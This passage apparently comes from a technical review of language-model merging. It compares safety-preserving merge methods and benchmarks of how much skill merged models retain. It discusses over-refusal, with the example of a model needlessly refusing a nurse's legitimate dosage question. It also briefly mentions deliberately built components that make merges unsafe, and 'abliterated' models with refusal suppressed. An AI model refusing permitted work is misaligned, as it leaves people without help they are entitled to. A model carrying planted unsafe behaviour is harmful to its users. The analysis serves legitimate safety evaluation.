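MergeAlign uses no safety data at all. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, took two specialists built from the pretrained Llama-3-8B, one in medicine and one in finance. They calculated each specialist's task vector, which they call the domain vector, and the task vector of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they call the alignment vector. Then they added both to the pretrained model:

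merged weights = pretrained weights + domain vector + alignment vector

This is task arithmetic with λ = 1. The two safety columns show the percentage of replies classified as safe, by Llama Guard 3 for 3,021 BeaverTails prompts and by MD-Judge for 659 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The domain scores are averages of five public tests.

| Model | Domain tests | BeaverTails | Provocative prompts |
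|---|---|---|---|
| Medical specialist | 61.4 | 67.8 | 29.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medicine | 58.1 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| MergeAlign, medicine | 61.3 | 99.7 | 98.3 |
| Finance specialist | 74.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on finance | 70.8 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| MergeAlign, finance | 74.1 | 99.7 | 97.9 |

On the 659 provocative prompts, the medical specialist gave 463 unsafe replies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 8 and the merge gave 11. A difference of three replies could easily be due to chance, so this merge was about as safe as its safest component.

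The domain averages hide some losses. The finance merge fell from 74.4 to 67.6 on ConvFinQA, which tests questions about financial reports, and from 63.6 to 58.2 at recognising names in financial text. A gain of almost nine points in classifying the sentiment of financial news offset most of this. On the specialist reading, retention averages over 99% but is about 91% in the worst case.

Why did an unsafe specialist do so little harm here? Part of the answer may be that MergeAlign doesn't weaken the alignment changes. Hammoud and colleagues used the general model as their base and moved some fraction λ of the way towards the specialist. If the specialist comes from the same pretrained model, the simplest version of their merge is equivalent to:

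merged weights = pretrained weights + λ × domain vector + (1 − λ) × alignment vector

Merging at λ = 0.5 halves every alignment change, whereas MergeAlign keeps each change in full. Thakkar and colleagues found that reducing either vector below full strength made the results worse. With SLERP, which blends the complete models, the medical merge replied safely to 95.5% of BeaverTails prompts and 92.3% of the provocative prompts. The two studies used different specialist models and classifiers, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

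Thakkar and colleagues also tried training the medical specialist for safety directly, using ORPO on 7,000 preference examples. Even when they trained all the weights, only 89.6% of its BeaverTails replies were safe, and its domain score fell to 58.6. This doesn't show that merging is generally better than safety training, because the merged model benefited from Meta's much larger alignment effort.

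With Qwen-2.5 models, MergeAlign made a coding model safer with little loss of skill, but it made the mathematics model both less safe and worse at mathematics. Using DARE to randomly drop half of each task vector's entries improved both results but did not solve the problem. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights, but that alone would not explain why safety also fell.

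### Repairing only some layers

A model can also lose its safety when a developer fine-tunes it on harmless data. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, tried to restore it by merging only the layers that seemed to have drifted. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small, low-rank change to add to them. Besides the model trained for a task, they trained a safe component on up to 2,500 dangerous prompts paired with safe replies. The method then works through the layers one at a time:

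1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the instruct model's weights. The result, V, is the change that alignment made to this layer.
2. Project the layer's fine-tuning change, ΔW, onto the directions in V, and measure how similar the result is to the original change:

   ρ = cosine similarity of ΔW and (V × Vᵀ × ΔW)

3. If ρ is below a threshold, usually around 0.7, blend in the safe component's change:

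   new change = α × ΔW + (1 − α) × safe change

   Otherwise, leave the layer alone.

With α = 0.8, a flagged layer combines 80% of its own fine-tuning change with 20% of the safe model's. The method flagged 28 of the 64 LoRA layers in Llama-2 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

The test can't distinguish updates that oppose the safety direction from those that reinforce it, although Djuhera and colleagues say it flags both unrelated and opposed updates. Reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses its projection, so ρ stays the same. The measure still worked much better than flagging layers by how much their weights had changed, which cut Llama-3.1's score on the GSM8K maths test to 42.1%.

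The next table shows results for models fine-tuned on GSM8K. The harm columns give the percentage of replies to DirectHarm, a public set of dangerous requests, that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe.

| Model | GSM8K before merge | GSM8K after merge | Harm, original instruct model | Harm, after fine-tuning | Harm, safe component | Harm, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
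| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 70.1 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 5.8 | 10.1 |

The merged models kept almost all of their task performance. Three of the four were also safer than the instruct model they were fine-tuned from, though none was as safe as its safe component. The Llama-2 merge gave nearly six times as many unsafe replies as its safe component. The pattern was the same on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. The Llama-2 merge scored 72.2% there, down from 72.6%, and 8.1% of its replies were unsafe.

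The strongest alternative to SafeMERGE was data mixing, which added 2,500 safety examples to the fine-tuning data. SafeMERGE had a lower DirectHarm rate in seven of the eight main comparisons and tied in the other. The mixed-data models were still getting safer as more safety examples were added, so a larger share of safety data might have narrowed the gap.

The benchmarks are standard, and a second classifier, ShieldGemma, gave very similar harm rates. But Djuhera and colleagues chose the thresholds and blending weights on the test sets, which is a weakness. They repeated the search for one model with separate validation data and found a similar threshold. They first reported the method on two models, in a 2025 workshop version. Extending it to four models shows that the result isn't specific to one model family, but it isn't an independent replication.

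### Restricting movement in safety-sensitive directions

Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, propose AlignMerge, which turns the merge into an optimisation problem. It starts from an instruction-tuned model and chooses a displacement δ, the change to make to all its weights, that minimises:

distance from the components + λ₁ × movement in safety-sensitive directions + λ₂ × (alignment shortfall)²

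- *Distance from the components* is the weighted average of the squared distances from δ to each component's own displacement. It weights changes by Fisher information, the sensitivity measure from Fisher merging. Safer components get more weight.
- *Movement in safety-sensitive directions* uses a second Fisher calculation, made on safety prompts. The method finds the few directions that most affect the model's answers to those prompts and penalises any movement along them.
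- *Alignment shortfall* is how far an alignment score falls below a chosen minimum. It is zero if the score is high enough.

The distance term alone gives an ordinary weighted average of the components' displacements, so the safety terms distinguish the method from plain averaging. Suppose this average would move the model 5 units along a safety-sensitive direction and 5 along a harmless one. If both directions count equally in the distance term and the safety penalty is four times as steep as that term, the method moves the model 5/(1 + 4) = 1 unit along the sensitive direction and the full 5 along the harmless one.

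Roy and colleagues tested AlignMerge on five model families, each time merging a safety-trained model with one or more specialist models. In the Llama-3 results below, the toxicity rate is the percentage of toxic outputs.

| Llama-3-8B model | Toxicity rate | AQI | Instruction following | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned starting model | 18.4 | 0.62 | 78.2 | 73.5 |
| Safety-trained component | 6.1 | 0.78 | 74.6 | 69.2 |
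| First specialist | 25.8 | 0.55 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| Second specialist | 24.1 | 0.57 | 83.1 | 80.3 |
| Plain averaging | 22.7 | 0.59 | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 0.77 | 82.0 | 79.6 |

AlignMerge's toxicity rate was about a third higher than the safety-trained component's. It still removed most of the specialists' toxicity and scored within about a point of the better specialist on both skills.

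The Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which measures how cleanly a model's internal activations separate safe from unsafe behaviour, needs more caution. Four of the five people who developed AlignMerge also helped develop AQI, and the method uses it as the alignment score that steers the merge. A high AQI after merging is therefore partly what the method was built to produce. The toxicity rate and a separate score from a language-model judge agree with the AQI result, which makes it more credible.

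The published formula also doesn't explain why AQI rose from 0.71 to 0.77 when the shortfall term was added. The formula sets the minimum alignment score no higher than the starting model's, which was 0.62. The merge already scored above that without the term, so adding it should have had no effect as long as the merge stayed above the minimum.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that no other laboratory has replicated their results, but their comparisons provide some outside evidence about the earlier methods. They measured a toxicity rate of 10.5% for the safety-data approach of Hammoud and colleagues, which they confusingly call MergeAlign, and 11.8% for SafeMERGE, both about half the rate for plain averaging. However, they describe SafeMERGE as swapping whole layers, whereas the original blends them, so they may have tested a different version.

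### Unsafe components and safe components are separate problems

All four studies merged a relatively safe model with a less safe one. The next table gives the percentage of unsafe or toxic replies for one or two merges from each study. The prompts and classifiers differ between studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Merge | Least safe component | Safest component | Merged model |
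|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and MAmmoTH, TIES with safety data | 35.2 | 8.5 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3 and OpenBioLLM, TIES with safety data | 51.7 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| MergeAlign, medicine, provocative prompts | 70.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| SafeMERGE, Llama-3.1 on GSM8K | 28.3 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| AlignMerge, Llama-3 | 25.8 | 6.1 | 8.3 |

Every merge was much safer than its least safe component but gave more unsafe replies than its safest one, although the latter difference could be due to chance for MergeAlign. The unsafe components in MergeAlign, the medical and finance specialists, came from a pretrained model without explicit safety training, while those in SafeMERGE were safe until fine-tuning made them less so.

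When two safe models are merged, an unsafe result can't be inherited from either one, so it must come from the merging itself. Perhaps the models learned to refuse through different changes to their weights, and averaging weakened both. The fair comparison is then with the least safe component, since a merged model that does worse has lost some of the safety that both components had.

None of the four main experiments isolates merges in which every component is safe. Roy and colleagues cite Hammoud and colleagues as showing that merges of individually safe models can become highly misaligned, but every merge in the cited study included a poorly aligned specialist. The three-way merge that was less safe than all its components makes such a failure plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. Motyka and colleagues came closer with their Polish models, whose safety scores barely changed after merging.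 But the test was small and the models shared their training data, so this is weak evidence about safe models from different developers.

Someone could also deliberately build a component that makes a merged model unsafe, so developers who merge downloaded models need to test the result as well as each component.

### Why a refusal rate can't measure safety

The opposite error is over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything is useless, but it gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful prompts. Adding harmless prompts doesn't help if the test reports only a combined refusal rate. Suppose a test has 100 prompts of each kind. One model refuses 95 harmful prompts and 5 harmless ones, and another refuses 60 harmful prompts and 40 harmless ones. Both refuse half the prompts, but the second model answers eight times as many harmful prompts and refuses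 eight times as many harmless ones.

The safety scores for MergeAlign, SafeMERGE and the merges by Hammoud and colleagues all come from harmful prompts, so some of the apparent recovery in safety could be indiscriminate refusal. Needless refusals can fall while unsafe replies rise. For example, Jinluan Yang and colleagues' best Llama-3 merge answered far more harmless prompts on OR-Bench but gave slightly more unsafe replies on Salad-Bench. Using a classifier to judge the content of each reply, instead of counting refusals, doesn't solve this, because needless refusals and repetitive nonsense contain nothing unsafe. A merge that has started to produce broken text can therefore look safer too.

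Good domain scores show that a merged model doesn't refuse everything, but they are a poor test for over-refusal because exam questions and sentiment labels seldom sound dangerous. A merged model could match the specialist model on every medical benchmark and still refuse to tell a nurse how much of a common painkiller is fatal, even though she has a good reason to ask.

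## How much of each component's skill survives on capability benchmarks?

A merge of five specialist models can keep nearly 100% of their performance on average and still lose one skill almost completely. In the newest large merging benchmark, that skill was tool use, which means calling an external program correctly. Instruction following also fell clearly, while mathematics and programming sometimes improved. The results depend heavily on the base model and on how the researchers trained the components and averaged the scores.

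### How the benchmarks are built

The three main benchmarks use components that the researchers trained themselves, one for each skill, from a shared base model, because a bad result from merging published models would be hard to interpret. Published models vary in quality, often combine several skills and can be incompatible even when they descend from the same model, as He, Zeng and colleagues point out in *MergeBench* (2025).

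| | PaLM-2 study (2024) | MergeBench (2025) | FusionEval (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | PaLM-2, 1 to 64 billion parameters | Llama 3 and Gemma 2, 2 to 9 billion | Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, 3 to 8 billion |
| Starting point | Pretrained or instruction-tuned | Pretrained or instruction-tuned | Pretrained |
| Components per merge | 2 to 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Skills | Eight language tasks, such as summarising and judging sentiment | Instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, code, safety | Mathematics, code, science, instruction following, tool use |
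| Retention reported | Mean | Mean | Mean and worst case |

The benchmarks also limit which data a merging method may use. In MergeBench, methods such as Fisher merging and RegMean get 1,000 of the original training examples. Methods with adjustable settings are tuned on substitute tasks, such as science questions from MMLU in place of the mathematics tests, so that the test questions aren't used for tuning.

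FusionEval is less strict. Its data-based methods get 128 examples per domain, but Cai and colleagues chose every method's settings using small subsets of the test questions. They acknowledge that the final scores are therefore not an independent test. Choosing settings this way would tend to raise the merged models' scores, so it can't explain the losses they found.

### Larger models and better starting points

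For the PaLM-2 study, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, researchers at Google and the University of North Carolina trained 64 components and ran 384 merges. They varied the model size, the merging method, and the number and choice of components.

Merged models retained more skill when their components were fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned model than from a pretrained one. With pretrained models of 8 billion parameters, mean retention fell from 66% to 39% as the number of components rose from two to eight. With instruction-tuned models of the same size, it fell only from 91% to 86%. Larger models also merged better, with a few exceptions. For instruction-tuned models with 64 billion parameters, plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES all gave similar results, close to those of the separate components.

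This is the best evidence that size helps, but the tasks were narrow. Learning to label an article's topic probably requires much smaller changes to a model than learning to write long mathematical solutions. He and colleagues note that the results are hard to reproduce because PaLM-2's weights and the study's testing software are private. Even in this study, the merged models often did worse than their components.

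### MergeBench: 57% to 107%

He et al. trained 40 components, one for each of five skills on each of eight base models. They used supervised fine-tuning and added reinforcement learning for the mathematics components of the larger models. The table gives mean retention as a percentage. The version of Localize-and-Stitch shown here keeps only the largest changes from each component and adds them to the base model, averaging them where the selections overlap.

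| Base model | Plain averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | Localize-and-Stitch (dataless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.4 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 91.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 89.9 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 98.3 | 104.6 | 101.1 | 105.0 |
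| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 94.4 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 95.2 |

The highest figure, 106.5%, came from a variant of task arithmetic on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Every merge from an instruction-tuned base kept at least 84%, which is consistent with the PaLM-2 results. He and colleagues think this is because components built from an instruction-tuned base share more of their training, so their weights end up closer together. Another likely reason is that an instruction-tuned base already has much of each skill, and the retention figure includes that existing skill.

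Some of the paper's conclusions go further than its results support. He et al. write that on the larger pretrained models, merging methods "consistently recover over 90%" of the components' performance, but only 6 of the 18 published results for those models exceed 90%. They also conclude that larger models merge better, which is true of nearly every method on the pretrained models. But with the instruction-tuned Llama models, all nine variants did worse at 8 billion parameters than at 3 billion. The comparison between sizes is also confounded, because the larger components had a learning rate five times as high, which probably moved their weights further from the base.

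How the scores were averaged also matters. He and colleagues define mean retention as the average of five ratios, one per skill. But for any one base model, dividing a merged model's average score by its published retention gives almost the same number for nearly every merging method (about 57.5 for Llama-3.1-8B). This would be expected if they had instead divided the merged model's average score by the components' average score, a ratio that hardly changes when a low-scoring skill collapses.

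A merge can have high published retention and still follow instructions poorly. When He and colleagues averaged five components fine-tuned from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, the merged model had a published retention of 81.1% but followed all the instructions in only 8.3% of IFEval prompts. A different merge of the same components scored 37.3%. If the instruction-following component did at least that well, plain averaging kept less than a quarter of its score. Merges of components fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored between 31.8% and 55.4%, so the choice of method still made a large difference to this skill.

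*Learning Not To Interfere* improves on these results by adapting MergeBench's instruction-tuned components before merging them. This adaptation raised the average score for all five merging methods tested. With TSVM on Gemma-2-9B, the merged model beat each component in that component's own domain, including safety. This is good evidence that one model of this size can hold all five skills, but not that merging the components without adapting them first would produce such a model.

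### Abilities outside the components' training

He et al. also tested whether merged models keep the general abilities their base models had before fine-tuning, using tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension, medical research questions and French-to-English translation. On average, TIES kept 91.7% of the base models' performance, plain averaging 91.0%, dataless Localize-and-Stitch 89.8% and task arithmetic 88.3%. Plain averaging shrinks each component's changes, so the merged model stays close to the base, which is why it does well on these tests and badly on newly trained skills.

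The losses were much larger for the bigger pretrained models. Merges of Gemma-2-2B kept 91% to 100% of the base model's performance, depending on the method, while merges of Gemma-2-9B kept 60% to 82%. The Llama models showed the same pattern. The larger components were trained with a higher learning rate, which is a likely cause, although He and colleagues didn't test this.

He and colleagues also compared the merges with multi-task models, each trained on all five skills. The multi-task models were generally better at the five skills, particularly when the tasks didn't conflict and the researchers could balance the data, but the merges kept more of the base model's other abilities. Training five specialists takes about as much computation as training one multi-task model, so merging saves little unless the specialists already exist.

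The PaLM-2 study found a similar advantage on four kinds of task that none of the components had learned. Most merges beat their base model on these tasks. Merges of more than six instruction-tuned components, each with at least 24 billion parameters, also beat a multi-task model.

Smaller reasoning models have given worse results. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026), merges of Qwen3-1.7B components averaged 64.8% on GSM8K and 41.7% on the programming test MBPP. No component specialised in either test. Optimising the merged weights directly raised the averages to 74.5% and 49.8%, about the level of the pretrained model. Searching for good merging coefficients caused severe forgetting in one case, where task arithmetic fell to 21.7% on MBPP, while gradient descent from the same merged model reached 50.0%. A developer who tunes a merge only on its target skills can therefore damage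 other skills without noticing.

Sun and colleagues found a more extreme case when they merged three public reasoning models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. On a test of making several tool calls at once, the base model scored 63.0% and the three components scored 47.0%, 1.5% and 56.5%. The merged model scored 37.5% with task arithmetic, 10.5% with TSVM and 0% with TIES. One component had almost lost the skill before merging, and several methods carried that loss into the merged model. Their own method, ResMerge, scored 43.5%, the highest of the four merged models but still well below the base model.

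### FusionEval: high averages and one lost skill

FusionEval tests more demanding skills. Its mathematics, code and science components learned to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned each component on between 180,000 and 334,000 examples, and they used eight tests:

- *Mathematics:* AIME24 and AIME25, each with 30 problems from a difficult American school competition.
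- *Code:* LCBv5 and LCBv6, with 279 and 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.
- *Science:* GPQA-Diamond, with 198 graduate-level questions.
- *Instruction following:* IFEval and IFBench, with 541 and 300 prompts that contain checkable instructions.
- *Tool use:* BFCLv3, with 4,441 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

The table gives retention in percent, with the mean first and the worst case second. Cai and colleagues didn't run every method on Llama-3.2-3B.

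| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.3 / 51.2 | 77.8 / 50.5 | – |
| Fisher merging | 72.9 / 54.2 | 67.7 / 44.2 | – |
| RegMean | 69.0 / 46.0 | 74.6 / 47.1 | – |
| TIES | 81.9 / 45.4 | 94.0 / 51.5 | 35.5 / 13.2 |
| DARE | 89.0 / 46.4 | 94.1 / 47.1 | 56.5 / 15.2 |
| DELLA | 88.0 / 47.1 | 99.0 / 56.1 | 56.8 / 11.4 |
| Localize-and-Stitch (dataless) | 89.4 / 47.8 | 97.7 / 58.0 | – |
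| Task arithmetic | 90.8 / 47.2 | 96.1 / 46.6 | 50.6 / 14.2 |

On Qwen3-8B, DELLA appears to lose only 1% of the components' performance. The individual scores are much less even.

| Test | Qwen3-4B component | Task arithmetic | Qwen3-8B component | DELLA | Llama component | DELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 73.4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 32.2 | 25.0 |
| AIME25 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 31.2 | 17.7 |
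| LCBv5 | 44.4 | 48.2 | 47.3 | 59.7 | 21.8 | 13.8 |
| LCBv6 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 43.5 | 51.3 | 23.1 | 13.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.9 | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.2 | 35.0 | 22.6 |
| IFEval | 86.0 | 69.4 | 84.6 | 71.9 | 77.5 | 45.6 |
| IFBench | 38.6 | 37.8 | 42.0 | 39.2 | 29.8 | 19.4 |
| BFCLv3 | 66.0 | 31.1 | 67.5 | 37.8 | 62.6 | 7.1 |

DELLA's mean retention of 99.0% on Qwen3-8B includes 126% on LCBv5, 85% on IFEval and 56% on tool use. If we cap each ratio at 100%, so that gains on code can't offset losses on tool use, the mean falls to about 92%. The choice of tests also raises the mean, because mathematics and code each count twice and tool use counts only once.

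In FusionEval, Cai and colleagues tested six merging methods on Llama-3.2-3B, and all six scored below the components on all eight tests. DELLA kept the most skill, with a mean of 56.8%. Task arithmetic kept 50.6%, compared with 72.9% in MergeBench, where He and colleagues merged components fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so the base model alone doesn't determine how well merging works. FusionEval's components learned harder skills and were trained for five passes through the data at a higher learning rate, while MergeBench's had two passes.

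### What 47% retention means for tool use

BFCLv3 gives a model descriptions of the available functions and checks whether it makes the right calls. On Qwen3-4B, the tool-use component scored 66.0 and the task-arithmetic merge 31.1, so its retention was 31.1/66.0, or 47%. That sounds as if almost half the skill survived, but the four components that never trained on tool use all scored 29.7 or 29.8. Measured from their level, the share of the specialist's advantage that survived is:

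(31.1 − 29.8) / (66.0 − 29.8) = 1.3 / 36.2 = 4%

The merged model is barely better at using tools than a component trained for mathematics. The four near-identical scores probably reflect tasks where the right response is to make no call, which a model passes automatically if it never produces a valid call.

The same calculation for other merges gives:

| Base model and method | Tool-use component | Best other component | Merged model | Retention | Share of advantage |
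|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, task arithmetic | 66.0 | 29.8 | 31.1 | 47% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B, Fisher merging | 66.0 | 29.8 | 45.1 | 68% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B, DELLA | 67.5 | 29.8 | 37.8 | 56% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B, Localize-and-Stitch | 67.5 | 29.8 | 39.1 | 58% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DELLA | 62.6 | 21.0 | 7.1 | 11% | −33% |

Fisher merging kept the most tool use on Qwen3-4B, but it scored only 39.8 on AIME24, compared with 67.5 for task arithmetic. Cai and colleagues also found Fisher settings that scored even higher on tool use, including one that reached 57.9. In their smaller screening tests, settings that improved tool use tended to lower mathematics and code scores. They then tried two methods that adjust a task-arithmetic merge afterwards. The larger improvement in worst-case retention was 4.2 points, on Qwen3-8B, but mean retention fell by 6.8 points. Distillation kept tool use almost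 intact on both Qwen models but requires further training.

In the two examples that Cai and colleagues published, the merged models still identified what the task required. One task asked for the highest common factor of 36 and 24. A low-scoring Fisher merge chose the right function and arguments, and even calculated the answer, 12, but it wrote the call in a format that the software couldn't read. Two examples can't show how common this is. If it is typical, merging damaged the models' ability to format calls more than their understanding of the tasks, although a formatting error still stops a call from running.

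Some merges do preserve tool use. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, merged coding, tool-use and long-context memory agents that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. Their method, RAM, averages the changes that several agents made to the same weight, but keeps or amplifies a change that only one agent made. It scored highest on 9 of 12 tests and beat the original agents on average. These agents started from an instruction-tuned model, which probably made the task easier than in FusionEval. RAM doesn't always preserve tool use, though. When Sun and colleagues applied it to their three reasoning models, it scored zero on the test of parallel tool calls, as TIES did.

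### Instruction following

Instruction following is the skill in FusionEval closest to an alignment objective. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction-following component scored 86.0 on IFEval, and the model merged with task arithmetic scored 69.4, which means it broke at least one instruction in about 90 more of the 541 prompts. The merged model kept 81% of the component's score, but only 39% of its 27.3-point lead over the code component, which scored 58.7 without special training in following instructions.

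The merging method made little difference. All eight training-free methods lost at least 15 points on IFEval with Qwen3-4B and at least 9 with Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best of the six merges scored 52.2, compared with 77.5 for the component.

Merging preserved more of the component's skill on IFBench. On Qwen3-4B, task arithmetic scored 37.8, close to the component's 38.6, and Localize-and-Stitch scored 42.3. IFBench uses less familiar kinds of instruction, and the component itself scored low on it. The component's training may have mainly taught it the kinds of instruction found in IFEval, so the merge lost some of that specialised skill but kept a more general ability. Cai and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

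Neither IFEval nor IFBench measures honesty or harmlessness, and a model could pass both while following a harmful request.

### Why some merges beat their components at reasoning

On Qwen3-8B, the DELLA merge scored higher than the relevant component on all five reasoning tests. The largest gain was on LCBv5, where it solved about 35 more of the 279 problems than the code component. Five of the eight training-free methods beat the code component on both programming tests.

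Tuning on test questions can't fully explain DELLA's gains. The questions Cai and colleagues used to choose settings included every AIME problem and 20 from LCBv5, but none from LCBv6 or GPQA-Diamond. DELLA still gained 7.8 points on LCBv6 and 5.3 on GPQA-Diamond.

Shared skills are a more likely explanation. If mathematics, code and science all rely on step-by-step reasoning, each component may have learned skills that help with the others' tasks. The next table compares all five components on one mathematics test and one programming test.

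| Model | Qwen3-8B, AIME24 | Qwen3-8B, LCBv5 | Llama-3.2-3B, AIME24 | Llama-3.2-3B, LCBv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics component | 74.6 | 28.5 | 32.2 | 2.1 |
| Code component | 58.8 | 47.3 | 2.2 | 21.8 |
| Science component | 40.6 | 24.2 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Instruction-following component | 29.4 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Tool-use component | 22.3 | 14.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| DELLA merge | 75.6 | 59.7 | 25.0 | 13.8 |

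On Qwen3-8B, the code component solved more than half the AIME24 problems, twice as many as the instruction-following component. On Llama-3.2-3B, the code component solved almost none. The merges beat their components only on the Qwen models, where reasoning skills carried over between domains.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Merging several models can also help by averaging out errors specific to one training run, which is why model soups work. Cai and colleagues didn't run a direct test, which would be to merge several code components and see whether the merged model improves as much without any mathematics or science.

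Some gains in other studies are too small to need an explanation. Sun and colleagues' TIES merge scored 20% on AIME25, twice its best component's score, but the difference is three problems out of 30.

### Adding components one at a time

A developer may get new specialists over several months and want to add each one to an existing merge. Cai and colleagues simulated this on Qwen3-4B. They started with the instruction-following component and added mathematics, science, code and tool use, in that order. With plain averaging, each step gives equal weight to the current model and the new component:

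new merged model = ½ × current merged model + ½ × new component

After four steps, the tool-use component has a coefficient of 1/2, code 1/4, science 1/8, and mathematics and instruction following 1/16 each. The table shows how three of the scores changed with plain averaging and DELLA.

| Component added | Averaging: AIME24 | Averaging: IFEval | Averaging: BFCLv3 | DELLA: AIME24 | DELLA: IFEval | DELLA: BFCLv3 |
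|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (start) | 16.7 | 86.0 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 86.0 | 29.8 |
| Mathematics | 42.3 | 69.7 | 29.8 | 65.2 | 62.7 | 29.8 |
| Science | 50.0 | 66.9 | 29.7 | 66.7 | 59.9 | 29.6 |
| Code | 53.3 | 62.4 | 29.8 | 67.5 | 61.6 | 29.8 |
| Tool use | 25.8 | 59.4 | 30.0 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 30.3 |

Most of the loss in instruction following came from the first merge. Mathematics performance kept improving as Cai and colleagues added science and code, even though averaging halved the mathematics component's coefficient each time. This is further evidence that the three reasoning components share useful changes.

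Adding the tool-use component had almost no benefit and did a lot of harm. With plain averaging, that component made up half of the average, yet the merged model scored only 30.0 on tool use, and its AIME24 score fell by more than half. Mean retention across all eight tests dropped from 74.4% to 58.3% with plain averaging and from 85.8% to 77.6% with DELLA. Merging all five components at once gave higher retention, at 66.3% with plain averaging and 88.0% with DELLA.

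TIES, by contrast, produced a final model that scored 50.7 on tool use, keeping 58% of the specialist's advantage, but only 41.0 on AIME24 and 53.5 on IFEval. Cai and colleagues added the components in only one order, so these results can't separate the effect of adding tool use from the effect of adding it last.

Order shouldn't matter with task arithmetic, because the method adds each task vector to the total. Cai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.3 for both the sequential and the joint merge, so by their formulas the two final models should be the same apart from rounding. However, the models' mean retention was 88.4% for one and 90.8% for the other, and their GPQA-Diamond scores were 45.1 and 51.4. Rounding and randomness in the models' answers are the most likely causes.

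That accidental repeat gives a rough idea of the noise in these benchmarks. The four best training-free methods on Qwen3-4B have mean retention between 88.0% and 90.8%, a range hardly wider than the gap between two supposedly identical models. Song and Zheng report growing calls for confidence intervals and significance tests in comparisons of merging methods. MergeBench reports no error bars because repeating the experiments would have cost too much. The loss of about 35 points in tool use is far too large to be noise, but noise may well explain the rankings among the leading methods.

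## What happens when components overlap or conflict, and can failure be predicted?

Most merging benchmarks use specialists with clearly separate jobs, but the models developers can download often overlap, and some undo what others learned. Averaging a dozen such models usually raises the average benchmark score a little, while methods that change the weights more tend to lower it. Merges of eight narrow specialists have done much worse, often ruining at least one skill. Large differences between the components' internal activations give some warning of this, and seem to predict it better than conflicts between their weights do. However, the studies that propose these predictors didn't test them on helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness.

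### Merging a dozen public models

Hitit and colleagues took four base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) and downloaded twelve fine-tuned checkpoints of each. The Llama 3.2 3B pool includes MergeBench's five specialists, a home-automation assistant and a model that evaluates offers from the television programme *Shark Tank*. It also contains both MergeBench's safety component and its direct opposite, an "abliterated" model whose maker has suppressed its tendency to refuse. Every pool has at least one abliterated model.

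For each base model, they merged random sets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 checkpoints, with 15 sets of each size, and then all 12. They tried six methods, including task arithmetic, TIES, Model Stock and TSVM, which are described earlier. The other two are Iso-C, which adds up the task vectors and gives every singular direction in the result the same strength, and subspace boosting, which strengthens the weaker directions of a merge made by task arithmetic or TIES.

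Only 12 of the 48 checkpoints beat their own base model on the average of sixteen tests. Each cell in the next table gives the merges' average change from the base model in percentage points, followed by the share of merges that beat it.

| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 (49%) | +0.74 (100%) | +1.02 (100%) |
| Model Stock | +0.02 (53%) | +0.09 (82%) | +0.13 (100%) |
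| TIES | +0.11 (78%) | +0.18 (87%) | +0.13 (75%) |
| Task arithmetic, boosted | −4.52 (23%) | −0.37 (63%) | +1.07 (100%) |
| TIES, boosted | +0.06 (72%) | +0.31 (97%) | +0.36 (100%) |
| TSVM | −1.41 (22%) | −2.04 (8%) | −2.36 (0%) |
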